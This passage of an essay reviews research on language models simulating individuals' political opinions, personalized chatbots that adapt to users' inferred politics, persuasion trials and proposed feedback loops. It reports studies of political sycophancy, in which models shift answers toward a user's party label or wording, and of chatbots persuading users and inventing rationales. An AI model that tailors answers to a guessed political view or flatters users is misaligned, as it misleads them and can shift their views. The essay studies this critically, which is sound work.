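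The simulated answers had correlations of 0.55 and 0.59 with the average answer of people with the same profile, but only 0.26 and 0.28 with the actual person's answers. Since people with identical profiles disagree, even an ideal prediction from these profiles would correlate with individuals' answers at only about 0.44, the square root of 0.19. Running the models repeatedly reproduced little of this disagreement, as the variation between runs was only 12 percent of the variation among real people that the profile left unexplained.

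Adding facts to a profile does not always make a model's predictions much more accurate. Suchecki and Florès cite 19 studies that used "digital twins" based on detailed data about each person. On average, the twins' answers correlated with the individuals' answers at only about 0.2. According to Park and colleagues, those twins drew on more than 500 survey answers per person and were barely better than twins based on demographics. The twins had to predict answers in new studies, whereas Park and colleagues predicted some answers in a broad social survey from other answers in the same survey. A personalized assistant would face both kinds of task, and may do much worse when an issue is unlike anything the user has discussed.

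In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) measured the exaggeration by having three models simulate responses to three American surveys. They gave each model people's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Simulated opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real ones, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. GPT-6.1-Sol, the only leading commercial model in the test, produced the most extreme figures. It answered all the questions for each person at once, which may have made its answers more consistent, but its results are no evidence that stronger models avoid the problem.

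### Why added randomness does not help

Developers can make simulated people less predictable by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, or by telling the model that real people hold mixed views. Both methods weaken the links between a simulated person's views on different issues, but they also make those views less stable.

Suppose answers on two issues correlate at 0.2 in a real public and at 0.4 in a simulated one. Real people's answers to the same question on two occasions correlate at 0.8, while the simulated people always repeat their answers, so theirs correlate at 1. Adding random noise with the same variance as the simulated answers halves both of their correlations, to 0.2 and 0.5. The correlation between issues is now correct, but the simulated people change their answers far too often. Noise reduces both correlations in the same proportion,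 so no amount of it can make both correct.

Bang and colleagues found this pattern in practice with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. The usual remedies produced simulated people whose answers to repeated questions were only 33 to 59 percent as stable as real people's. Real respondents switched sides on 8.1 percent of questions over ten days, while the simulated ones switched on 15 to 18 percent. When the researchers forced the simulated people to answer consistently, the excessive links between issues returned.

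Bang and colleagues instead add lasting differences between people. They give each simulated person random priorities among six values, a level of interest in politics, and a list of subjects on which the person departs from others who share their politics. In one example, a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics is noticeably more conservative than similar people on taxes and more liberal on regulating banks. These departures stay in the prompt for every question, so they weaken the links between issues without making the person inconsistent. Following Converse, Bang and colleagues give no departures to people who follow politics closely, and departures on about four subjects in five to people who rarely do.

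Two adjustments follow. The first makes each person's answers more consistent by widening the model's split between options, so that 60–40 becomes about 94–6. The second shifts the answers until each party's totals match those of a real survey.

When Qwen simulated answers to the survey used to develop the method, correlations between unrelated issues were then only 1.10 times as strong as in real people's answers, and simulated people switched sides on 7.4 percent of questions. The researchers also compared methods when simulated answers were 90 percent as stable as human ones, using two open models and three surveys. Their method reproduced the correlations between questions best in all six combinations, though its lead in one could easily be due to chance.

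The simulations still contain a good deal of error. On a measure of total difference, the table of correlations for the public simulated with Qwen differed from the real public's by 1.68, while the tables for two groups of real people differed by 1.10. The other open model, Gemma, produced people who almost never changed sides (0.4 percent). GPT-6.1-Sol applied each departure too uniformly to every question on a subject, and in one of two comparisons a simple instruction about mixed views worked better. Simulated people also overreacted to how news stories presented an issue. Real answers moved by 0.10 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.39 to 0.48 for Qwen with the new method and 0.64 without it.

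The departures from party positions are random, which is a more serious limit for personalization. They make the simulated public more realistic, but a particular Democrat in the survey may have had no conservative views on taxes. Bang and colleagues don't claim to reproduce individuals. An assistant would need information about where its user disagrees with her party.

### Training a model to reason toward one person's answers

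Berdoz and colleagues tried to improve such guesses by having a model write a short argument before each answer. They trained a separate model for each of 21 American voters. During training, the model attempts each question several times and is rewarded mostly for matching the voter's recorded answer. Attempts that score above the average for that question are then made more likely.

The survey recorded people's answers but not their reasons, so the arguments come from models. Before the reward stage, the researchers showed each model examples in which a larger language model argued for both sides of every question. One of the resulting models represented a right-leaning voter. Before training, the model disagreed with the statement that it is no great problem if some people have better chances in life than others. After training, it agreed, arguing that some inequality rewards hard work,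 though the voter's own reason might have been quite different.

The researchers also trained models for 18 candidates in Swiss elections and six German parties. They scored the models with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to each possible answer so that a model can't do well by always choosing the most common one. The best model scored 70.7 for the Swiss candidates, where random guessing would score 50. It scored 53.2 for the German parties and 45.4 for the American voters, where random guessing would score 33.3. These scores are 41, 30 and 18 percent of the way from random guessing to a perfect score of 100.

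This comparison can't show that voters are harder to model because their views are less coherent than politicians' views. The Swiss questions allowed only yes or no, while the others had a neutral option, and the German parties supplied many more training examples. The American result also rests on 12 test questions per person, and nobody asked those voters the same questions again soon afterwards, so it can't be compared with how consistently they repeat their own answers.

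Reasoning helped in most cases. Adding the reward stage raised the score by 1 to 6 points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, the exception being one of the three models of American voters. Listing a voter's other answers in the prompt did worse than random guessing, but these were fairly small models, and the same approach worked much better with Claude Opus 5.5 in Park and colleagues' study.

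A more accurate answer could still come with a false explanation. If the assistant presented its argument to the user as her own reasoning, she would have little way to tell that a model had made it up.

### Matching individuals and matching the public

Predicting each person's most likely answer can misrepresent the group as a whole. If each of 100 people says "increase aid" 60 percent of the time, a survey will show a split of about 60 to 40. A model that predicts this way will produce a split of 100 to 0, even though no other method would match more individual answers.

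Simulations can also predict individuals' answers fairly well while reproducing the public's totals less accurately than a sample of real people does. Park and colleagues compared their participants' answers with the public results of the 2022 General Social Survey on 132 questions. Matching the survey's totals would have required changing an average of 7 percent of the participants' answers, compared with 11 percent of the answers from simulations based on interviews and surveys. But the simulations matched 72 percent of individual answers, while predicting that every participant would give the survey's most common answer matched only 56 percent.

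*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) looks for this conflict in the way developers write prompts. Three models used six facts about each of 340 Americans to predict two of that person's opinions about vaccines. When asked whether vaccines are safe, 26 percent of the people neither agreed nor disagreed, but the models predicted that answer for only 0 to 5 percent.

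The researchers then varied the prompt. Moving the person's party to the top of the profile and writing the profile as a formal survey record made the models' answers agree more closely with individuals' reported confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety. The improvement was clear in two models and less certain in the third. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the formal style raised individual agreement on average but moved the overall distribution of answers further from that of people's real answers.

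This is weaker evidence of a conflict than it seems. The measure of agreement can rise when predictions become more spread out without becoming more accurate, and Claude's squared errors grew slightly. Better information about each person can also improve both results at once. In Park and colleagues' study, adding interviews and surveys to the demographic profile raised individual accuracy and halved the error in the average answer to each question. The conflict arises mainly when a developer has to choose how to use the same limited information.

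If digital twins voted on people's behalf, having each twin choose its owner's likeliest answer could reverse the result. Suppose 45 of 100 people always favour a proposal, and the other 55 favour it 40 percent of the time. If the people voted themselves, about 67 would typically support the proposal, and it would pass. If their twins voted, it would fail by 55 votes to 45.

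## Chatbots that adapt to users' politics and their effect on users

Researchers score simulated respondents against answers that people gave without seeing the simulation. But a chatbot's user reads what it writes and may change her mind. If the chatbot has adapted its answers to a guess about her politics, those answers could shift her views toward that guess and make the guess look accurate. This could happen only if chatbots in everyday use adapt their political answers to individual users and those answers change what the users think.

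### An audit of ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms

Most audits of chatbots' political answers use a developer interface, where the model has no record of the user. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) instead used people's own accounts for *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, CITP recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intention, which the researchers didn't pass on to ChatGPT.

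A browser extension then put each question to ChatGPT four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. One question was how tariffs had affected the country. Another was whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race, with the cost of living given as the user's top concern. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on.

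ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers used repeated answers to measure this ordinary variation. The difference between answers with memory on and answers with memory off was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the difference between two answers with memory off. Memory also moved answers an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party.

This shift of 0.10 standard deviations is very small. CITP equates 0.12 standard deviations with roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, so 0.10 is about 0.08 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an answer given with memory on would favour the user's side more than one given with memory off about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect. The same average could result from nearly every answer moving slightly or from about one in twelve moving by a full point.

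The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice. They also found no substantial differences in sources or tone, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised.

These results are preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change as they refine their methods and data. The evidence that answers moved toward the user's own side is statistically weaker than the evidence that memory changed them at all. ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even when memory is off, so the audit may miss some personalization. The audit also doesn't show what ChatGPT was responding to. A user may have told ChatGPT her opinion of tariffs, or ChatGPT may have inferred her politics from her job.

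### Stated views, inferred views and sycophancy

Suppose a user says she wants to increase foreign aid and asks which candidate agrees with her. The right answer depends on her view, so the assistant should adapt to it. If she has never mentioned aid, but the assistant knows which party she supports and answers as if she shared that party's position, the assistant is adapting to an inferred view. If she asks whether past aid reduced child deaths, the answer doesn't depend on her view. An assistant that says yes to supporters of aid and no to opponents is sycophantic, whether they stated their views or the assistant inferred them.

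Agreement alone is weak evidence of sycophancy. *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024) reports that five early chatbots, given 333 opinions on subjects such as abortion and climate change, agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. But a chatbot might agree that climate change is a serious threat because the evidence supports it. A better test is to have users on opposite sides of an issue ask the same model the same question, and compare the answers.

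Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, tested whether 21 models adapt to users' politics in Brazil, using 56 pairs of opposing statements about subjects such as welfare, security and the environment. Each model rated the statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" under three conditions. It was given no information about the user, a sentence saying that the user identified with the political left, or a sentence saying that the user identified with the right. All 21 models moved toward the user's side. Without information about the user, all but one leaned left, but with a right-wing user the vast majority leaned right. Shifts were largest on the economy and security, and smaller on corruption and democratic institutions.

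This test probably overstates how much chatbots adapt to users in ordinary use. The models could reply only with a rating, and the sentence about the user was their only context, so they may have treated it as a hint about which rating to give. Results also differed greatly between models, and the number of parameters did not explain the differences.

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ten political subjects in the United States, Britain and Australia, using invented biographies that varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education. On a five-point scale, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points in models that anyone can download, and by 0.61 and 0.68 points in two commercial models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects, which varied from model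 to model.

The Brazilian users and the users in these biographies had stated an ideology, but not a view on the issue in question. A model that changes its answer on immigration because the user is conservative is therefore inferring what she thinks about immigration. By the earlier calculation from Lauderdale and colleagues' figures, even someone who knew a person's exact ideological position would guess her side of a typical issue correctly only about 62% of the time. Many of the users these models adapted to would therefore have received an answer tailored to a view they didn't hold.

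Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effects of stated opinions and political labels separately. They asked 13 models to comment on short news items, each containing evidence for both sides of an American policy question. Some prompts described the user as a member of one of nine political groups identified by Pew Research Center, such as "Committed Conservatives". Some included a first-person argument for one side, and others included both or neither. Three AI judges scored the models' comments from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

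Models that responded strongly to labels tended to respond weakly to opinions. For Kimi K2.5, the difference between its largest shifts toward right-wing and left-wing groups was 15.8 points, but it moved slightly away from opinions that users stated. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference was 4.6 points for labels and 10.3 for opinions. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.76. A test that used only stated opinions would have ranked Kimi among the models least prone to adapt.

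The models sometimes responded more to the user's label than to what the user had said. When a user from the "Committed Conservatives" group argued for a left-wing position, the comments of Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved to the right by almost 7 points. Such a model would serve Converse's self-described Socialist badly. He wanted private business to run electric power and housing, but even if he said so plainly, he could still receive an answer written for a typical Socialist.

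Users may also find it harder to notice when a model adapts to a label than when it adapts to an opinion they stated. Labels clearly moved the comments, but the judges found that only 20 percent of comments left out one side's facts or arguments when the model had just a label, compared with 28 percent when the user stated an opinion and 9 percent when the models knew nothing about the user. A user who hasn't expressed an opinion also has less reason to suspect that the model is agreeing with her.

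The exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain. In a check on 100 comments, human ratings correlated at only 0.63 with the AI judges' average. Each label also came with a summary of the group's politics, so the models had less to infer than they would from a user's job or home town. And the prompt asked for an opinion, while many people ask chatbots for information.

### Wording and memory as political signals

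A user's word choice can reveal her politics even if she doesn't state a view or name a party. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed politically loaded words in otherwise identical questions, for example from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". Averaged over ten models, this moved answers by 0.74 points on the five-point scale, always in the direction the wording suggested. The downloadable models switched sides in 17 percent of pairs, and the commercial ones in 4 percent. A user who has picked up her party's vocabulary may therefore get an answer closer to the party's position, even from an assistant that has no memory of her.

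Adding a political premise to the question had a larger effect, 1.14 points on average, but this is harder to interpret. There is no contradiction between saying that immigration puts pressure on public services and saying that it helps the economy grow. A model's answers may differ because the two questions concern different facts.

For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) set up ChatGPT accounts for invented users with typical Republican or Democratic views on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes, stored either in memory or in custom instructions. They then asked eight questions on other subjects. When they asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT recommended securing borders and enforcing immigration laws if the custom instructions contained Republican views. With Democratic views, it recommended action on climate change, universal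 education and promoting human rights.

The contrast is striking, but chance may explain some of it because most questions had only one answer per condition. On a measure of shared vocabulary from 0 to 1, a comparison of the answers to the Republican and Democratic users scored 0.24 when their views were in memory. A comparison of the answers to the Republican user through memory and through custom instructions scored 0.23. The measure therefore provides no evidence that ChatGPT distinguished the two users, but it compares only words and can miss differences in meaning.

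ChatGPT's memory also depended on how the conversation went. It stored nothing when the researchers repeated the four statements up to ten times, but it stored views after they discussed the reasons for those views with it. It then saved support for diversity programmes at the first mention. For the Republican user, it offered counterarguments and had not stored opposition to those programmes after 20 prompts, so the researchers had to tell it to remember. The researchers used single accounts on a 2025 version of ChatGPT and discussed the subjects in different orders, so this difference may not reflect a political bias. The tests do show that a stored profile can leave out opinions a user has stated many times.

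In these controlled tests, models adapted much more than ChatGPT did in the Princeton audit. One likely reason is that the tests put a clear political signal right before the question, whereas most of what ChatGPT remembers about a user probably has nothing to do with politics. The audit also asked mainly for information, which leaves less room to take sides than a request for a rating or an opinion. But most of the tests involved a single question, so they may miss some adaptation. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) reports that the context of long conversations can lead a model to start mirroring its user's views.

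### Trials of persuasion

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested whether models' political leanings influence the people who talk to them. They first measured the positions of 43 models and found that the same model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one subject and to the right of strong Republicans on another. They then picked the models that leaned furthest left and furthest right on each of four subjects: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes.

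In the experiment, 1,523 Americans considered a policy proposal on each of the four subjects. They discussed most of the proposals with a model for three minutes each, then said whether they supported or opposed them. The researchers told some models to argue for one side and others only to stay on topic. A comparison group gave its opinion without a chat or after a chat with a model that presented both sides.

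Models not instructed to argue for a side had no detectable effect (−0.2 percentage points). Instructing them to do so increased their influence by 10.6 points. The estimates imply that a person otherwise equally likely to choose the conservative or the liberal side would have a 68 percent chance of choosing the conservative side after a chat with a model arguing for it, and a 39 percent chance after a chat with a model arguing against it.

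The models' own leanings may have had no effect because they rarely showed in the conversations. Aldahoul and colleagues collected several models' answers to 883 political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT, and AI judges classed 64 to 81 percent of the answers as neutral, depending on the model. Ordinary conversations also cover facts and definitions, where a model's leaning matters little.

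The experiment rules out a large effect of ordinary chat but not a very small one. For the same evenly balanced person, the 95 percent confidence interval allows a shift of up to about 2 percentage points toward the model's side. A shift that small would hardly matter in one conversation, but it could matter over hundreds if the shifts added up.

The models moved people by an average of 3.5 points across all the chats. Aldahoul and colleagues compare this with effects of about 1 to 2 points in studies of campaign advertising. The average is a poor guide to the effect of chatbots in general, because it depends on how many participants the researchers assigned to models told to argue. The advertising studies also measured votes or views of candidates, which are probably harder to change than an opinion on a policy that someone has just read about.

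Chatbots can affect voting intentions too. Soares and colleagues describe a 2025 *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues in which models argued for particular candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. As in the experiment on policy proposals, the models were trying to persuade people. The conversations changed voting intentions more than traditional campaign advertisements do. In some conditions, the models made more inaccurate statements and were still persuasive.

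Aldahoul and colleagues asked for opinions immediately after each chat, so their results can't show how long the changes last. They note that research on other sources of political influence, such as news media and campaigns, has tended to find small effects that decay quickly. Chatbots could be an exception, but establishing this would require follow-up interviews weeks or months later.

A personalized assistant also differs from the models in these trials because it leans toward the user's side. In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, people moved more when a model argued for their own party than when it argued against it. The researchers had predicted no difference, and the result was not statistically significant within either type of chat alone, so it needs replication. If it holds, an assistant that leans toward its users' parties would push them in the direction they move more easily.

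### Conversations in which both sides move

In most persuasion trials, only the person's opinion can change. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured changes in both the person's and the chatbot's positions. They recruited 266 Americans to consider questions such as whether high schools should require community service. One group read a statement opposing their view, and two groups debated GPT-4o, which was instructed to oppose their view. In one of the debating groups, the model was also given each person's background, general opinions and initial answer.

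The model's position moved more than people's did. On a five-point scale, it moved by an average of 1.2 points without the personal information and 1.5 points with it, in most cases toward the person's view. People's own answers moved by about 0.9 points in both groups that debated and 0.7 points among those who only read a statement, a difference that chance could explain. These averages count changes in either direction, so some people may have moved further from the model's position.

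Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalization amplified the shifts on both sides, but the evidence is weak. With just over 80 people in each group, a difference between 1.2 and 1.5 points could easily arise by chance. The difference between the two groups of people was much smaller.

Participants noticed that the model had moved closer to them, but they underestimated how far. A user could therefore mistake the model's agreement for independent support, when the model had started with the opposing view and shifted toward the user's. The model held its original position only because the researchers had instructed it to, so an assistant without that instruction might have agreed sooner. Participants mostly kept their original views, so the experiment is better evidence that chatbots can reinforce opinions than that they can change them.

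### An illustrative feedback loop

The following example is an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose that 0 on a scale means no preference on foreign aid, and 1 means full agreement with the policy of the user's party. She stands at 0.2, but the assistant infers from her party that she stands at 1 and slants its answers accordingly. If each exchange moves her 5 percent of the remaining distance, her position after *n* exchanges is:

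1 − 0.8 × 0.95ⁿ

Since 0.95²⁰ is 0.36, her position after 20 exchanges is 0.71. The profile's error has fallen from 0.8 to 0.29, although the assistant has learned nothing about her. A developer who compared the profile with her latest answer would think it had been roughly right from the start.

Two changes make the example more realistic. First, persuasion fades, so before each new exchange she loses a tenth of the distance she has moved from 0.2. Second, the slant that the Princeton audit measured was small, so each exchange moves her 0.5 percent of the remaining distance, a tenth of the original 5 percent.

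| Pull of each exchange | Fading between exchanges | Position after 20 | Position after 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 0.5% | None | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Without fading, a weaker pull only slows the loop, and 200 weak exchanges move her as far as 20 strong ones. Fading limits how far she moves, because she eventually loses as much between exchanges as she gains from each one. With both a weak pull and fading, she stops at 0.23, far from the party's position. How long a chat's effects last may therefore matter more than how strong they are at first, but the trials above provide much less evidence about their duration.

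The example also assumes that every exchange has the same influence. In Jiang and colleagues' debates, people changed their position less often as the conversation went on, which suggests that later exchanges would have less effect. Most people also don't discuss foreign aid with a chatbot 20 times. If an ordinary answer has no effect, which Aldahoul and colleagues' results don't rule out, the user stays at 0.2 no matter how often she asks.

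Outside information could move the user in either direction. A news report on a successful aid programme might pull her back toward 0.2 or past it. If she mostly follows media that favour her party, or hears its leader's position, she could reach 0.71 without a chatbot. Chatbots might also expose people to arguments they wouldn't otherwise meet. In *Yapay zeka modelleri kullanıcıların siyasi görüşlerine göre yanıtlarını değiştirebiliyor* (Yıldırım, 2026), Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam comments on the Brazilian results and warns against assuming that chatbots always increase polarization, since they may reduce it under some conditions.

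If an assistant asked the user for her view at the start, it could aim at 0.2 instead of 1 and would have no reason to pull her toward her party. But it could still keep her at 0.2, even if she had chosen that position only when asked.

### What evidence would reveal a loop

A profile may predict a user's answers better over time because the assistant changed her views, but also because it learned more about her or because she followed her party for other reasons. A panel survey of chatbot users would also leave the cause unclear, since people who use personalized assistants may differ from people who turn personalization off.

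A convincing test would randomly assign people to use a chatbot with memory on or off for several months. Researchers would survey their political views outside the chatbot before and after, and record what the chatbot had inferred about them. For people with memory off, researchers could compile this profile without letting the chatbot use it. The most informative issues would be those on which the chatbot had guessed wrong. If its guesses influence users' views, people with memory on should move toward the wrong guess more than people with memory off. Surveying both groups again some months after the trial would show how quickly any effect fades.

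If people's positions on the scale above fluctuate between surveys with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the loop moves them by 0.03, as in the last row of the table, such a trial would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the move. It would need fewer than 20 in each group to detect a move from 0.2 to 0.71.

The trial could also test a more direct influence, in which the assistant tells users what their views are. In the Swedish choice blindness experiments, giving people a single false report of their own answers still affected some of those answers a week later. An assistant makes a similar report when it says "since you favour cutting aid". Researchers could randomly vary whether assistants mention the views in a user's profile or use them silently, and compare how closely the two groups' later views match their profiles.

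## Arguments over which version of a person's views to use

A trial could show whether an assistant had changed a user's views, but not which of those views it should have matched. Suppose an American user complains about her rent in January and says the country should admit fewer immigrants. In April her mother's care home is short of staff, and she says it should admit more. In September she reads about rising rents and says fewer again. In October she asks for help choosing between two Senate candidates, one who would halve the number of work visas and one who would double it.

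Gârbacea argues that developers should personalize models even when people's preferences are unstable. Averaging people's ideologies imposes some set of values, so a model trained on the average isn't neutral either. Adapting to each person would help those in the minority without making the model worse for the majority. To deal with unstable preferences, Gârbacea proposes modeling them better. A system could learn on several timescales, so that a passing mood affects one conversation and a lasting taste affects all of them, and it could ask the user or act cautiously when unsure.

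This works for preferences that should vary with the situation. A user may want short answers when she is in a hurry and long ones at the weekend, and an assistant can provide both. But a country can't admit fewer immigrants when she is thinking about rent and more when she is thinking about the care home. She has to cast one vote for all contexts, even though her answer depends on the context. Other political attitudes, such as party loyalty and views on abortion, often last for many years. Gârbacea's distinction between stable and context-dependent preferences therefore covers some political views but not hers on immigration.

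Gârbacea does treat value-laden topics as a special case, where personalization requires transparency, user control and a way to contest the system's inferences. Those safeguards would let the user correct her profile, but they don't determine which of her three remarks the assistant should use.

### The latest opinion or an average

If a person says one thing in April and another in September, the simplest choice is to use the September remark. People are entitled to change their minds, and an assistant that cited April against September would be holding them to an old remark. But the newer remark may reflect a passing fluctuation rather than a lasting change. In Hill and Kriesi's Swiss panel, people who wavered far outnumbered those who had durably changed sides.

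Using the latest remark and averaging all of them are two versions of one rule, which engineers use to track a moving quantity with a noisy instrument:

new estimate = (1 − *K*) × old estimate + *K* × latest remark

*K* is the share of the weight given to a person's latest remark, so if *K* is 1, only that remark counts. Suppose her real view drifts between remarks with variance *q*, and each remark adds independent noise with variance *r*. After many remarks, the best *K* satisfies *K*² ÷ (1 − *K*) = *q* ÷ *r*. If drift and noise are equal, *K* is 0.62. If noise is ten times as large as drift, *K* is 0.27, so the latest remark gets 27 percent of the weight, the one before it 20 percent and the one before that 14 percent.

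The developer would have to know how much this user's views on this issue drift, and three remarks aren't enough to tell. The rule also ignores her reasons, which Keswani and colleagues think developers will need to tell reflection from tiredness. If she said in September that a study of housing costs had changed her mind, that remark would deserve much more weight than one prompted by a headline.

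Averaging also discards the content of her remarks. Two remarks for fewer immigrants and one for more average out to "slightly fewer", which she never asked for. She may want fewer immigrants overall but more care workers, in which case her remarks never conflicted and neither candidate's plan suits her.

### Why errors cancel in a public but not in a person

In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued that collective opinion is stable and meaningful even though individuals' answers fluctuate, because averaging across a large population cancels out random fluctuations. Suppose that 20 percent of a million voters have a real view on the visa plans and favour expansion by 60 to 40, while the rest toss a coin. Support for expansion will be about 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 50, or 52 percent. Chance will usually move that figure by less than a tenth of a point, so the majority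 among people with real views will almost always prevail.

Now suppose a frightening news story makes the coin favour cuts 55 percent of the time. Support for expansion falls to 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 45, or 48 percent, and the majority changes sides. A larger electorate would only make this outcome more certain, because the errors now share a direction. (Ghafouri and colleagues raise the same objection to averaging the ratings that developers use for training.)

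In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels looked for shared errors of this kind in US presidential elections. He estimated that incumbents did almost five percentage points better, and Democrats almost two points better, than they would have if every voter had been fully informed. The estimate assumes that uninformed voters, once informed, would vote like well-informed people of the same age, income, race and so on.

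Even when errors cancel, the result describes the public as a whole, not individual voters. The 52 percent figure in the first example is reliable, but an assistant can learn almost nothing from it about one voter, who is probably answering at random. Averaging her own remarks instead would work only if she had made many of them on varied occasions, but there are only three here, and two followed complaints about rent.

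### Values instead of policies

The user may have cared about affordable housing and her mother's care all year, while only her conclusions about immigration changed. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. On their account, an assistant that serves someone for years can't target her preferences, because these change over time, vary with context and depend on other people. It should instead understand the values that produce them.

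The kidney study offers some evidence that people's priorities can be steadier than their answers. Of the 208 participants whose answers were relatively unstable, 55 had fairly stable priorities, as estimated from all their choices. The priorities of the other 153 also seemed to shift, but unstable answers make these estimates noisier, so some of these people may have had steadier priorities than the estimates suggest.

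Evidence is mixed on how firmly people hold political values. Paul Goren's *Party Identification and Core Political Values* (2005) used an American panel from 1992 to 1996 and found that party loyalty was more stable than belief in equal opportunity, limited government, traditional family values or moral tolerance. Party loyalty also shaped three of these four values, and none of them shaped party loyalty. In *Core Political Values and the Long-Term Shaping of Partisanship*, Geoffrey Evans and Anja Neundorf found the reverse in a British panel from 1991 to 2007. Views on equality and free enterprise were more stable than party loyalty and influenced it much more than it influenced them. In the Swedish park experiment, people were no better at noticing reversals of their answers about moral principles than of their answers about current issues.

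Even if a person's values were steady, the assistant would still have to work out which policies fit them. In the European simulations by Suchecki and Florès, profiles that included people's personal values explained only 19 percent of the variation in their attitudes. The American user's two values also seem to favour different candidates, and she has said nothing that shows how she would weigh one against the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that some values have no common scale, and that in such cases an assistant should help the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is better. On that view, the assistant can use her values to decide what to cover in a comparison of the candidates (rents and care homes), but not which candidate to recommend.

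### Considered opinion

Perhaps the assistant should match what a person would think after studying the subject and hearing the arguments. The best evidence on such opinions comes from deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of people, bring them together to discuss the issues, and survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one called America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas, where they read balanced briefings, talked in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned experts who disagreed. They rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the event. A control group of 844 answered the same questions without attending.

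On 20 of the 26 proposals that divided the parties most, the average Democrat and the average Republican moved closer together. Republican opinion on the toughest immigration proposals moved by as much as 40 percentage points. The control group's views hardly changed.

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups again ten months later. They combined answers on the 26 divisive proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

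| Issue | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | About 30% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | About 15% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | About 15% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | Nearly all |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |

The remaining shifts also seem to disappear when compared with the control group's changes over the same period. Effects on voting appeared to last longer. A year after the weekend, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement, since participants followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their opinions worth hearing. Some of the gap probably existed beforehand, because participants started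 out slightly more liberal than the control group. But participants with middling scores were more likely to back Biden than a statistical model predicted from their earlier views and characteristics.

Fading is a minor problem for the original purpose of these polls, which is to advise governments on what the public thinks when it has just examined an issue, but it matters more for a stored profile. If the user had attended such a weekend in January, by October her profile might contain a considered opinion that she no longer held. Using that opinion against her current view without her permission would overrule her, even if, as a defender could say, it was her best judgment, made with better information than a headline about rents.

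It is also unclear whether deliberation reveals a view that people already had or gives them a new one. When organisers of earlier deliberative polls tested the parts of the process separately, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. Discussion therefore seems to matter, and so does who takes part in it. The organisers in Dallas assigned participants to small groups at random, so researchers could test this. If groups that started with similar views ended up further apart than chance would explain, a participant's considered opinion would depend partly on her assigned group.

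An assistant might lead such a discussion itself. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a language model as a mediator for small groups in Britain. Members wrote their opinions on a question, and the model drafted possible group statements. It selected one by predicting how each member would rank them, then revised it after members criticised it. The experiments had 5,734 participants in total. In direct comparisons, people chose the model's statements over those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Members' views often moved closer together afterwards.

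The mediator used predictions about individuals to find a statement the group could accept. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) cite an earlier system of this kind by Bakker and colleagues as evidence that models can learn individual preferences. But a statement that five people can accept may not be what any of them would have concluded alone. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin examines automated deliberation on a larger scale, with a follow-up at the US midterm elections a year later, and asks whether people's considered judgments influence how they vote. That question is more relevant to a personal assistant than whether a group reached agreement.

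The assistant could also skip the discussion and predict its result. In Dallas the average participant moved 1.17 points to the left on immigration, so the assistant might shift its estimate of her view by the same amount. It would then be attributing to her an opinion based on other people's reactions to a debate she had never heard.

### Views that the assistant can change

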